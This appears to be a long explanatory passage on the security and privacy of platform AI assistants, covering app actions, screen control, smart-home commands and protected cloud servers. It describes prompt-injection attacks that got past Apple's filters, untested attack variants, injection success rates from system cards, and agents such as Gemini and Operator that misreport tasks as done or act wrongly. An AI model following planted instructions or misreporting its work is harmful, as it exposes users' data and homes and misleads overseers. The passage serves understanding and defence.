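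The output in the published example is an insult to the user. RSAC argues that an attacker could have done much worse in an app that gives the model access to sensitive data, such as health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editor. According to Particle News' *Researchers bypass Apple Intelligence guardrails with prompt injection and Unicode trick*, the team also inserted a fake contact, which would change the user's data.

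RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and a million people were using apps vulnerable to the attack. The range is wide because RSAC worked from the number of app reviews and guessed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one.

The result is only indirect evidence about Siri. RSAC attacked the small model through the interface that Apple offers to apps, which does not involve Siri's tools or the confirmations around them. RSAC also reported the flaw in October 2025, eleven months before Siri AI came out. The 76% success rate therefore does not estimate how often an e-mail could mislead Siri today.

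The test showed that filters and trained safeguards can fail together against one well-made input. The operating system supplies the same model to every app, so the flaw exposed all of them, though a single update could also protect them all. Apple hardened the model in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. AppleInsider notes that the company has not publicly explained what it changed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the update stops this kind of attack or mainly the version that RSAC reported.

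### Demonstrations and real attacks

None of this work involved an unwilling victim. Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts and homes, and RSAC had seen no evidence of anyone using its method. The Copilot flaw of 2025 also had no known victims. In their 2025 paper, Nassi and colleagues list the small number of real-world attacks as one reason the industry has underestimated the risk.

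The lack of known victims is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. People notice when their windows open by themselves, so a wave of such attacks would probably become known. Data theft is harder to notice. The customer in the plumber example sees a correct calendar entry, and if the burglar uses the code a month later, people might never trace the burglary to an e-mail.

Nassi and colleagues also warn of two variants they did not test. In one, the user does not have to ask anything, because software such as Apple's notification summaries runs a model on each message as it arrives. In the other, the attacker hides an instruction in public text, such as a restaurant's name on Google Maps, and waits for any assistant to read it. The attacker would then not need to know the victim's e-mail address.

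### Training, marking and filtering

Developers can train the model itself to be harder to mislead. They build tasks in which an e-mail or web page contains a planted instruction, and reward the model when it finishes the user's task without following that instruction. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the resistance applies wherever the text comes from.

However, too much of this training would make an assistant less useful, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in outside text, such as the steps in a landlord's e-mail. A low rate of successful injections is therefore more impressive if the model also completes its tasks. The same was true of leaks in Goel and Gurevych's tests, where an agent could avoid leaking information by refusing to do the task.

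Spotlighting marks untrusted text to tell the model to read it as data, not follow it as instructions. In Apple's framework, a developer can write a short function that tags text such as posts from a public feed each time before the conversation goes to the model. Ordinary code adds the tags reliably, but the model respects them only with some probability. Apple warns that an attacker can write an injection that overrides the tags, but still recommends them because some models may enforce the distinction between data and instructions better than others.

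Developers also have to apply spotlighting carefully. In Apple's framework the tags last for only one agent step, so the function has to add them again at the next. They protect only text that somebody has identified as untrusted. If the assistant copies a sentence from the plumber's e-mail into a calendar entry, the entry looks like the user's own, and a developer who marks only e-mails will miss it.

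The same function can remove sensitive data instead of marking text. Apple suggests replacing personal details with a placeholder before the model receives them. An attack may still mislead the model, but it cannot steal the removed details. This works for a credit card number that the task does not need. It would not work for the door code, which the model has to send, unless other software filled in the code afterwards.

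Classifiers are separate models that scan incoming text for planted instructions or check the main model's output before it takes effect. A company can update one quickly, without retraining the main model, and Google made them part of its response to the Gemini attacks. Their main difficulty is false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 200, a person who gets 100 messages a day would see a false alarm every other day and perhaps never a real one, and would soon start ignoring the alarms. Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

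Output filters can catch abuse by looking for offensive words, as Nassi and colleagues recommend. But a call that e-mails a short message looks the same to a filter whether the address belongs to a plumber or a burglar.

All these defences look most effective against attacks their designers have already collected. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted their methods to each defence could break most of the published defences they tried, including many that had seemed nearly perfect.

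### Success rates in 2026

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The 2026 cards show rapid progress, at least for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
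| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed agent tasks, 1 attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed agent tasks, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed agent tasks, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed agent tasks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |

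Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's February system card. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but more than one in six attacks succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the attacker had usually succeeded even with the safeguards on. Platform assistants that use screen control may face a similar risk.

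Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the browser result and the rates after 15 attempts, and lists two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, at 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic built the benchmark for the mixed tasks with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become so resistant that their scores barely differed.

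OpenAI measured direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. Indirect attacks, in which instructions are hidden in material from a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and about 3% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads mail, but it is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.2% because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

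OpenAI's direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such weaknesses. Nassi and colleagues assumed in 2025 that getting past good defences would take an AI expert and months of work. A model that produces attacks automatically makes that assumption less reliable, although it also helps developers find weaknesses before attackers do.

Zero failures in 129 browser-use scenarios is encouraging but doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If each scenario were a single independent trial, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with that result. On the mixed tasks, if each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. The measured figure is 2.0%, which suggests that the failures cluster in certain situations. An attacker who finds one of those situations could do considerably better than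 the average.

Even a 0.2% success rate leaves many victims at the scale of a phone platform. At that rate, the attack would succeed about 2,000 times if sent to a million assistants, compared with the roughly 50,000 times it would get past a filter that stops 95% of attacks. Real attackers may succeed less often, because test designers choose attacks that have a chance of working, or more often, because real attackers can keep adapting. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

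The figures also don't apply to Siri AI or Gemini, which run on different models with different filters. They show that a well-trained model can now resist most known attacks, so Schneier's claim that models have no ability to separate commands from data is out of date. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### The model as a place for a control

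Training a model to ignore planted instructions covers more of what an assistant does than most safeguards can. Every action, whether a declared action or a tap on the screen, begins as output from the model, so a model that ignores a planted instruction prevents all the harm that instruction could have caused. Spotlighting and input filters cover only the text that a developer has marked or sent through the filter, which may not include words in a photo or on the screen.

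The model also has the user's request, which is the best available evidence of what the user wanted. It can infer that a question about Thursday's appointments is no reason to open a window. A filter that scans only the invitation has to judge it by its wording.

Once a model accepts a planted instruction, users cannot rely on its training to protect them. A separate classifier may still catch the result, but it is also a model that reads the attacker's text. RSAC's inputs got past Apple's filters and the model's own safeguards at the same time.

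The company that trains the model decides how much resistance to build in and how to test it. Users have no setting for this. An app developer who calls Claude or Gemini through Apple's framework gets whatever resistance that model has, and the next version may have more or less. Developers who want a firm rule, for instance that nothing gets deleted without the user's consent, have to write it in code outside the model. Apple likewise advises them to start with deterministic controls, whose guarantees are easier to check, and add probabilistic ones on top.

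## How the assistant acts in apps and connected devices

A rule in ordinary code can stop an action only if the code can identify the action. That depends on whether the assistant calls a declared action or operates the app by screen control. Both methods can send the same message, but they give a safeguard very different information to check.

### A declared action from start to finish

Apple's developer talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) shows how to build a declared action for UnicornChat, a sample chat app. In the example, the user asks Siri to send a unicorn called Glow a message asking for movie recommendations.

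1. The developer describes the app's content as entities, which are structured records. A contact has a name and an identifier, and a message has a body and an author.
2. The developer writes an App Intent that adopts Apple's "sendMessage" schema. A schema is a template that fixes what an action does and which inputs it takes, in this case a recipient and a text.
3. Adopting the schema adds the action to what Apple calls the Siri Toolbox, alongside actions from other apps.
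4. When the request arrives, the model chooses the action that fits it.
5. Siri works out which contact "Glow" refers to and fills in the recipient and the text. If something is missing, the schema tells Siri how to ask for it.
6. The system runs the intent. UnicornChat's own code sends the message, without the app opening, and returns the sent message as an entity.

The model has little freedom here because it chooses from a list and fills in blanks. *Bring your app to Siri* (2024) explains that Apple trained its models on the schemas, which at the time covered more than 100 actions in twelve areas such as mail and photos. The template can also require parts that a safeguard needs. In the UnicornChat demonstration, Apple's programming tool would not build the app until the app also had an action for drafting messages, because Siri needs a draft when it must ask for confirmation.

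The assistant is most likely to go wrong when choosing the inputs, and sometimes when choosing the app. If the user knows two people called Glow, a correctly formed request can still go to the wrong one. Siri also learns which app a person uses for each contact, so it may send a message to a colleague through a work chat that the user didn't name. This is convenient, but it can put a private remark in an employer's system.

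On iOS 27, one app cannot call another app's intents directly, according to a developer who asked at a public question session in June whether an app could act as its own orchestrator. Apple (2026) did not dispute this and described a system orchestrator that runs actions from many apps. Siri does this for spoken requests, and Apple's Shortcuts app does it for sequences that users assemble. Any chain of intents across several apps therefore runs through Apple's software, which makes that software a good place for a check and gives Apple a position that no maker of a rival assistant has.

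NowSecure (2026), a company that tests the security of mobile apps, points out that developers still decide which actions their app exposes but no longer decide when Siri selects them. If the app used to show a warning screen before a sensitive action, developers can't assume that the user has seen it when Siri selects that action.

### Actions without a template

Siri AI launched with support for a limited set of schemas, and apps that fitted none of them had to rely on fixed phrases. At the June session, another developer asked why Apple did not let apps describe their abilities in plain text, as other AI companies did. Apple began allowing this in November. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, reports that a developer preview in the iOS 27.3 beta lets Siri use any custom App Intent. Developers can choose up to 40 intents per app to offer as tools, according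 to Voorhees (2026) in *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs*. The App Store will accept apps with these features in the spring.

Developers can also add "skills", which are text files that specify which actions Siri should use for a complicated request, in what order, and what it should not do. The model first receives only each available skill's name and short description, and loads the full text when it needs it. A skill can chain up to 32 calls.

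This makes Siri far more useful but less predictable. If an action adopts Apple's schema for deleting photos, the system can identify in advance that it destroys data and use that when rating its risk. A custom action called "tidy up" comes with only the developer's description. A skill adds another company's text to the prompt for the model to follow. Apple's app review may catch a malicious skill, but a carelessly written one could also lead Siri to choose the wrong action.

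The preview also lets users leave out the app's name. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes an example from the journalist Benjamin Mayo in which Siri takes "change the ride address" to mean a ride-sharing app because that app is showing a live status display. With two rides under way, Siri would have to guess which one the user meant or ask.

### Android and Windows

Android calls declared actions AppFunctions and supports them in Android 16 and later. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* (2026), a function called "createTask" takes a text title and, optionally, a location and a valid due date and time. A software library lists the app's functions in a file, which Android indexes. The assistant then reads the functions' descriptions, picks a function and calls it with its inputs. The descriptions come from comments in the app's code, so a vague comment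 can mislead the model.

Unlike Apple, Google designed its system so that other apps and assistants can call these functions if they have special permission. In May 2026, Google was still testing the connection to Gemini privately, and only a limited number of apps and system agents could use the whole system. Google had announced in February that Samsung's photo gallery was an early example, and that Gemini could already handle calendars, notes and to-do lists on phones from several manufacturers.

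One of Google's examples shows that the input types guarantee little. The user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's e-mail and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The first function returns the e-mail's contents, and the second accepts a list of text strings. "Rice noodles" fits that type, but so does any sentence in the e-mail, including an instruction for an assistant that reads the list later.

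Windows relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A program that follows it gives an AI model a list of tools and their inputs. In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a Windows registry where agents can find such programs, including connections to the file manager and the system settings. Tool calls resemble those on a phone, but Windows isolates traditional programs so little that the program behind a narrow tool may be able to do much more than the tool's description covers, unless that program runs in an isolated session.

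### Acting through the screen

Most apps have many functions that their developers haven't declared. Google says it is therefore also developing screen control, which requires no work from the app's developer.

The assistant controls a screen by repeating a loop. It takes a screenshot, often along with the list of buttons and text fields that the operating system keeps for blind users' screen readers. The model is given these, the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and it outputs one action, such as tapping a point, typing text, scrolling or going back. Software carries out the action, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished. Ordering a pizza can take dozens of rounds.

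The sandbox normally stops one app from reading another app's screen or pressing its buttons. Android lets users grant these abilities to accessibility services, which are meant for people with disabilities, and a phone's maker can build in stronger permissions. An ordinary iPhone app cannot tap in other apps. Siri also reads the screen, but according to Apple's guidance for developers, it acts through App Intents.

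Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the Android version. The user permits Gemini to read and operate other apps' screens, either always or one request at a time. In mid-2026 the feature was a beta for selected apps on recent Pixel and Samsung phones in the United States and Korea. Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone environment on the device, where the user can watch, stop the task or take over. Google says this environment limits Gemini to certain apps and keeps it out of the rest of the phone.

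Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the final step of a purchase. When the feature launched in March, Android Authority reported that Google does not let Gemini press the last "place order" or "pay" button. Yet Google's help page lists a purchase without the user's permission as a possible mistake. Both statements can be true if a model has to recognize the button, because it will sometimes misread one that is labeled "Slide to confirm" or shows only a picture of a basket.

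Google plans to extend screen control beyond ordering meals and booking rides. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* suggests that Gemini could find a class syllabus in Gmail and put the required books in a shopping cart. Gemini would then be acting in a shopping app based on untrusted content from an e-mail.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already tried screen control with far fewer limits. On 1 December 2025 it released a preview of a phone assistant, named after its chatbot Doubao, on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. The assistant could compare prices across shopping apps, fill a cart and order food, even though ByteDance had no agreement with the companies that ran those apps.

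The assistant read the screen and used an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software create taps and keystrokes in any app. Android reserves this permission for software digitally signed by the phone maker, so an app from an app store cannot get it. ByteDance said users had to authorize its use.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, was logging them out or blocking them from logging in. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent, WeChat's owner, said it had done nothing special and that the assistant had probably set off existing security checks. Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay and several large banks' apps also blocked the assistant or told users to turn it off. On 5 December ByteDance withdrew it from banking and payment apps, and restricted its use in some games and for collecting the rewards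 that apps give active users.

The companies behind the blocked apps had a good security reason to object, because Android malware works much like this, reading a banking app's screen and tapping for the victim to steal money. They also had a commercial reason. An assistant that does the shopping doesn't look at advertisements, and whoever runs it can steer customers to another shop. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

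The dispute also exposed a practical problem with screen control. The user had consented and the phone's maker had cooperated, but WeChat could not let the assistant read out a message while blocking it from making a payment. It could only try to detect the automation and end the session. With declared actions, an app can offer some functions to an assistant and withhold others.

### What a check has to work with

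If software between the model and the apps has to approve each action, what it receives depends on how the assistant acts.

| Task | With a declared action | With screen control |
|---|---|---|
| Send the door code | A function for sending messages, a recipient and a text | Typed characters, then a tap at a point |
| Delete a photo | A delete function and the photo's identifier | Two taps at different points |
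| Set the heating to 21°C | A temperature function and the number 21 | A drag along a dial |

For the declared action, a programmer could write a few lines of code to ensure that door codes go only to the user's contacts. With screen control, the software first has to work out which conversation is open, what the assistant has typed and whether the tap will send it. The list of screen elements may show that the tap will fall inside a button labelled "Send", but the app or web page supplies that label, and some buttons have none. The screen can also change after the assistant takes a screenshot. If an advertisement loads and pushes the buttons down, the tap lands on something else.

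Some coarse rules still work well when the assistant operates apps through the screen. Ordinary code can limit the assistant to one app and stop it at password fields, which Android apps normally mark as such. But the code can't easily distinguish ordering one pizza from ordering ten.

Checks on declared actions can also miss effects, because they rely on what the app has declared, which may differ from what its code does. Apple's schemas fix an action's inputs and outputs, but the developer writes the code in between. A function for creating a task, for example, might also notify everyone in a shared project.

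A rule on declared actions also needs a barrier that keeps the assistant from getting around the rule by tapping through the same app. Google has such a barrier in Gemini, whose screen control does not work in apps that offer a declared connection. Gemini uses the declared connection where it can.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Google warns that Gemini can tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report that a task is done when it isn't. It advises against using screen control in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information, and tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including mistaken purchases.

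In tests, AI agents have improved rapidly at short tasks on phones. AndroidWorld, a benchmark that Rawles and colleagues at Google published in 2024, has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. It checks the state of the phone after each task, so an agent gets no credit just for reporting success. The best agent in the original paper completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with about 80% for people. By the end of 2025, several agents had passed 90%.

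Longer tasks were much harder. In December 2025, Kong and colleagues published MobileWorld. Its 201 tasks take about 28 steps on average, roughly twice as many as AndroidWorld's, and most involve more than one app. The best system completed 51.7% of them, and the best single model without a separate planner completed 20.9%. The agents had particular trouble when they needed to ask the user for missing information. These results are a year old and current models probably do better, but the effect of length remains. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake is ever corrected, a 14-step task would succeed 87% of the time and a 28-step task 75%. The same arithmetic applies to declared actions, so a Siri skill that used all 32 of its calls would finish without a mistake about 72% of the time.

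A success rate does not measure how much harm the failures did. It counts an agent that gives up on a pizza order the same as one that sends ten pizzas to a former address. In January 2025, OpenAI assessed the severity of mistakes made by Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. Without safeguards, the model made 13 harmful mistakes in 100 tasks. The user could easily have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or potentially serious, and included an e-mail to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model is long out of date, so the kinds of mistake matter more than how often it made them. A filter searching for attacks would not have flagged either the e-mail or the reminder.

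An assistant can recover from a mistake more easily when the app reports what went wrong. Google's sample code for a note-taking app rejects a new task that has neither a title nor any content and returns an error explaining why, so the model can correct the call. An assistant working through the screen may see only that nothing changed, and Rawles and colleagues found that the early agents often failed to adapt after a mistake.

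An assistant that retries an action may perform it twice, for example by placing a second order when the first went through but the confirmation never arrived. Apps can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring requests that repeat a number. Apple's *App Intents updates* (2026) describes a related tool that lets an app detect whether the user cancelled an action or the action timed out, so that the app can clean up.

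It is less clear what happens to the rest of a chain of actions when one fails. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how Siri handles a partly completed task and whether an app can get a record of what Siri did in that app. An Apple engineer replied that the question belonged in another part of the forum. Apple may well have an answer, but developers need it before they let Siri combine their apps' actions with those of other apps.

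### Locks, heaters and plugs

The orchestrator unlocks a door with a call much like the one it uses to add a calendar entry. Many home devices now follow Matter, a standard that Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung support. Matter defines commands for each type of device. A lock accepts "lock" and "unlock", and a thermostat accepts a target temperature in hundredths of a degree.

Because these commands are precise, the device can enforce limits. Matter allows a lock to require a PIN for remote unlocking and a thermostat to reject temperatures outside a set range. These limits hold even if the assistant has misunderstood the user or an outsider has manipulated it, as in the calendar attack on Gemini. However, if the orchestrator stores the PIN and adds it to every call, the PIN protects against strangers on the network but not against the assistant's mistakes.

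A connected device usually has no information about what its action will affect. A smart plug receives the same "off" command whether a lamp, a freezer or an aquarium pump is plugged into it. Setting the heating to 14°C is a sensible way to save energy in an empty house, but it is dangerous if a frail person is asleep upstairs. A safety check would need information about what is connected and who is at home, and the assistant itself may be the software that holds it. Users can help by giving their devices clear names. They can also keep anything dangerous out of the assistant's control, which is easier than describing every situation in which the assistant could use it safely.

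### What undo can repair

Apple lets developers add an undo function to an App Intent. Undo works best when the effects stay within the app. An added calendar entry can be removed without consequences, and the iPhone keeps deleted photos for 30 days.

Once an action affects someone else, whether it can be undone depends on timing and on other people. Apple's Messages app lets a user withdraw a message for two minutes after sending it, but the recipient may already have read it. A restaurant can cancel an order until the cook starts on it. Relocking a door doesn't remove anyone who came in while it was unlocked, and turning off a heater doesn't reverse any harm the heat has already done to a plant or a pet.

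If the assistant has sent the door code to a burglar, the user can't take the message back but can change the code. This fully fixes the problem if the user finds out before the burglar comes, so the user needs a record that shows where the message went. When the assistant operates an app through its screen, even a simple mistake may be hard to correct. There may be no undo function to call, and the assistant has to navigate back through the app using the same loop that produced the mistake.

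Designers can avoid some of these problems by putting the irreversible step last. Gemini fills the cart and then asks the user to place the order, so a mistake before then leaves at most unwanted items in the cart. An e-mail program can hold a message for half a minute before sending it. A delay is less useful for a lock, because the person asking is usually waiting at the door.

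## Cloud servers, outside models and third-party tools

In the plumber example, the model could have run on the phone or on a server. If it ran on a server, the e-mail and the door code left the phone before the assistant acted, and no undo function can bring them back. A request may go to the platform maker's own servers, to another company's model, or to a tool that an outside developer runs. Users get strong technical guarantees when it goes to the platform maker's servers and very few when it goes to an outside developer's tool.

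### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An ordinary cloud service decrypts its customers' data on machines that some employees can log in to, and relies mainly on company policy to keep those employees from looking at it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to prevent such access with technical limits instead.

1. Before Apple puts a new version of the server software into use, it publishes the software. It also records a fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole software image, in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
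2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs, so Apple's servers do not receive the phone's internet address.
3. Each server that might handle the request presents an attestation, a certificate that the server's hardware signs and that contains the fingerprint of the software it is running.
4. The phone verifies the signature and checks the fingerprint against the public log. If either check fails, it sends that server nothing.
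5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

The phone checks the server before it sends anything, because a later audit could not retrieve a leaked message. Converge Digest notes that Apple also publishes research tools so that outsiders can inspect the software. Apple also requires that its own staff have no way to log in to a running server and look at data, even during a breakdown. An attacker who takes over one server must not be able to steer a particular person's requests to it.

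### PCC on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, now run on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud. These are the tasks that make Siri AI an agent. Apple's own servers remain in use, InfoQ (2026) reports, and the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

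The largest of the Gemini-derived models behind Siri has about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American. Google helped build the models, but that alone does not give it access to what people ask Siri. A model is a file of numbers, so data would reach Google only if the software running the model sent it. Researchers can check for this in the published software images.

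Apple designs both the chips and the software in its own data centres. On Google Cloud, the phone has to trust certificates that depend on Intel processors, NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip, in a building that Google controls. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. It worked on recent Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with such a key can make a compromised machine look genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a data centre's operator could carry it out but a remote attacker could not.

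Apple requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to attest to the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps a permanent public record of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, so a stolen key should not be enough to pass off another computer as part of the fleet. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, write that the joint platform meets Apple's goals.

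Apple said it would phase in these protections during a preview over the summer, and promised an updated security guide and access to live servers for researchers later in the year. Scientific American judged in June that until outsiders could inspect the arrangement, users would largely have to take Apple's word for its security. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that most consumers cannot inspect code, but publishing it at least lets others test the company's claims.

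### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes protected servers that run Gemini models, a relay that hides the user's internet address, and anonymous tokens that let a phone prove it may use the service without revealing whose it is. The first features to use the system included Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. These protections cover only features that run on the system, not necessarily everything a person asks Gemini. Pixel owners can check a network log to see when their phone has used it.

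At launch, outsiders could verify less of Google's system than of Apple's. The phone checks the first server it reaches, and that server relies on Google's internal systems to verify the machines behind it, including those that run the model. Google published fingerprints of the software but put off letting experts inspect the attestation evidence until a future release.

Google paid for an outside review by NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, which spent 100 person-days on the system. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the servers, or the AMD technology that protects some of the servers. The reviewers found that under certain conditions an attacker could identify a user from the timing of traffic through the relay. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users at once makes it difficult to identify one of them this way, according to The Hacker News' *Google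 Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves which software a server is running, and it stays valid even if that software has a flaw. WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages works on the same principle, and the security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes several vulnerabilities that broke the system's privacy guarantees. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, has fixed them all. One general cause of such vulnerabilities is an input that the fingerprint does not cover. If a server reads a settings file after the hardware has computed the fingerprint, an attacker who changes that file can change what the server does without changing its certificate.

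An attestation may also fail to prove that the phone is talking to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the phone verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the certificate to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's system for WhatsApp. The summary does not mention Apple's or Google's systems, and Apple's record of approved machines should make such a diversion harder.

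Other companies may also handle a request on its way to the protected server, since some AI services reach their customers through resellers. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. As a result, a large reseller disconnected three providers, one of which apparently offered only protected servers. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion about such providers in general, but they are a reason not to treat the label as proof of safety.

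Above all, an attestation does not show that the model behaves well. Suppose PCC works perfectly on the plumber request, so that the phone verifies the server, no Apple or Google employee can read the door code, and the server deletes everything afterwards. If the model follows the hidden line in the e-mail, it still tells the phone to send the code to the burglar. PCC is designed to protect data from the people who run the servers, not from what the assistant does with it. Advertising that describes a platform assistant as private can easily obscure this difference.

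Attestation has an indirect benefit. If the fingerprint covers the model as well as the software around it, researchers can confirm that they tested the model people are using. An ordinary cloud service can change its model without telling anyone.

### Encrypted messages on protected servers

The case against sending data to any server is strongest for messages in apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. End-to-end encryption means that only the participants' devices can decrypt a chat. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue for EFF in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that AI features make it less clear who can read a chat. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a computer on which systems like PCC rely.) They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need a company's server, which adds another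 machine on which the chat can be read. More broadly, EFF holds that an operating system's AI should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, points out that a trustworthy server must keep data from being copied off the machine, run exactly the software the user expects, and prove its state to someone without physical access to it. If any of these fails, the chat is no longer private. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by the technologist who wrote the ACLU's analysis, calls these foundations shaky, especially when the adversary is a company as powerful as Meta, and advises people who want AI in their chats to run it on their own devices. *AI Assistants* adds that encryption and secure hardware give fundamentally different kinds of guarantee, since encryption rests largely on mathematics, while secure hardware relies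 on a chip made by one party and kept by another.

The makers reply that the useful models do not fit on a phone. Google's paper makes this argument and lists encrypted messages and screen content among the data a proactive assistant needs. Meta argues that its design preserves the purpose of encryption. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone connects only to software whose fingerprint is in a ledger that a third party keeps, and encrypts each request with a temporary key that Meta cannot access.

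Both sides can cite the WhatsApp audit, which found serious flaws in a carefully designed, well-funded system but also led Meta to fix them before launch. The added risk of cloud processing depends on who could already read the data. Most e-mail providers can read the mail they store, so sending an e-mail to PCC as part of a request adds little risk. With an encrypted chat, cloud processing adds an outside party where there was none, and the other people in the chat did not choose it. It therefore seems reasonable to require an explicit opt-in for encrypted chats but not for ordinary mail. Signal goes further and now blocks AI agents by default.

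A protected server is a clear improvement over an ordinary chatbot. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* advises readers who cannot assess the risk to keep AI away from their messages. For those who still want the feature, it suggests Siri AI with Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as a way to avoid giving the messages to OpenAI.

### When Siri hands a request to ChatGPT

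Apple has let Siri pass requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT since late 2024. By default, Siri asks the user before passing on each request, but users can turn this off with the Confirm ChatGPT Requests switch, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. In the June beta of iOS 27, the new Siri app answered with Siri unless the user switched to ChatGPT, according to Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026).

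OpenAI receives the request and anything attached to it, such as a photo or a document. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, it also receives the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on a general location. What happens next depends on whether the user is signed in to a ChatGPT account.

| | Siri AI on PCC | ChatGPT, no account | ChatGPT, signed in |
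|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Apple, partly on Google's machines | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Keeps the request | No | No | May keep it |
| Trains models on it | No | No | May do so |
| What backs this up | Published software and attestation | OpenAI's policy | OpenAI's policy and the user's account settings |

The middle column comes from OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*. A phone can't check this information the way it checks a PCC server, though it may well be accurate. Someone who signs in to ChatGPT to get a paid plan's features also changes the privacy terms for every later question asked through Siri, and may not realize it.

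Apple also collects the number and approximate size of these requests, and separately collects information about requests that people make through Siri. *AppleStorm*, which the researcher Magid presented at a security conference in 2025, showed that ChatGPT requests passed through Apple's servers and that some also went to Apple's search service. That finding predates Siri AI, so the routing may have changed.

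The confirmation question is a sensible place to ask for consent because it comes before the data leaves. But it is about where the data goes, and people may pay little attention to what they are sending. A user who attaches a lease and asks ChatGPT to explain it also sends OpenAI the landlord's name, address and bank details.

### Extensions and the choice of model

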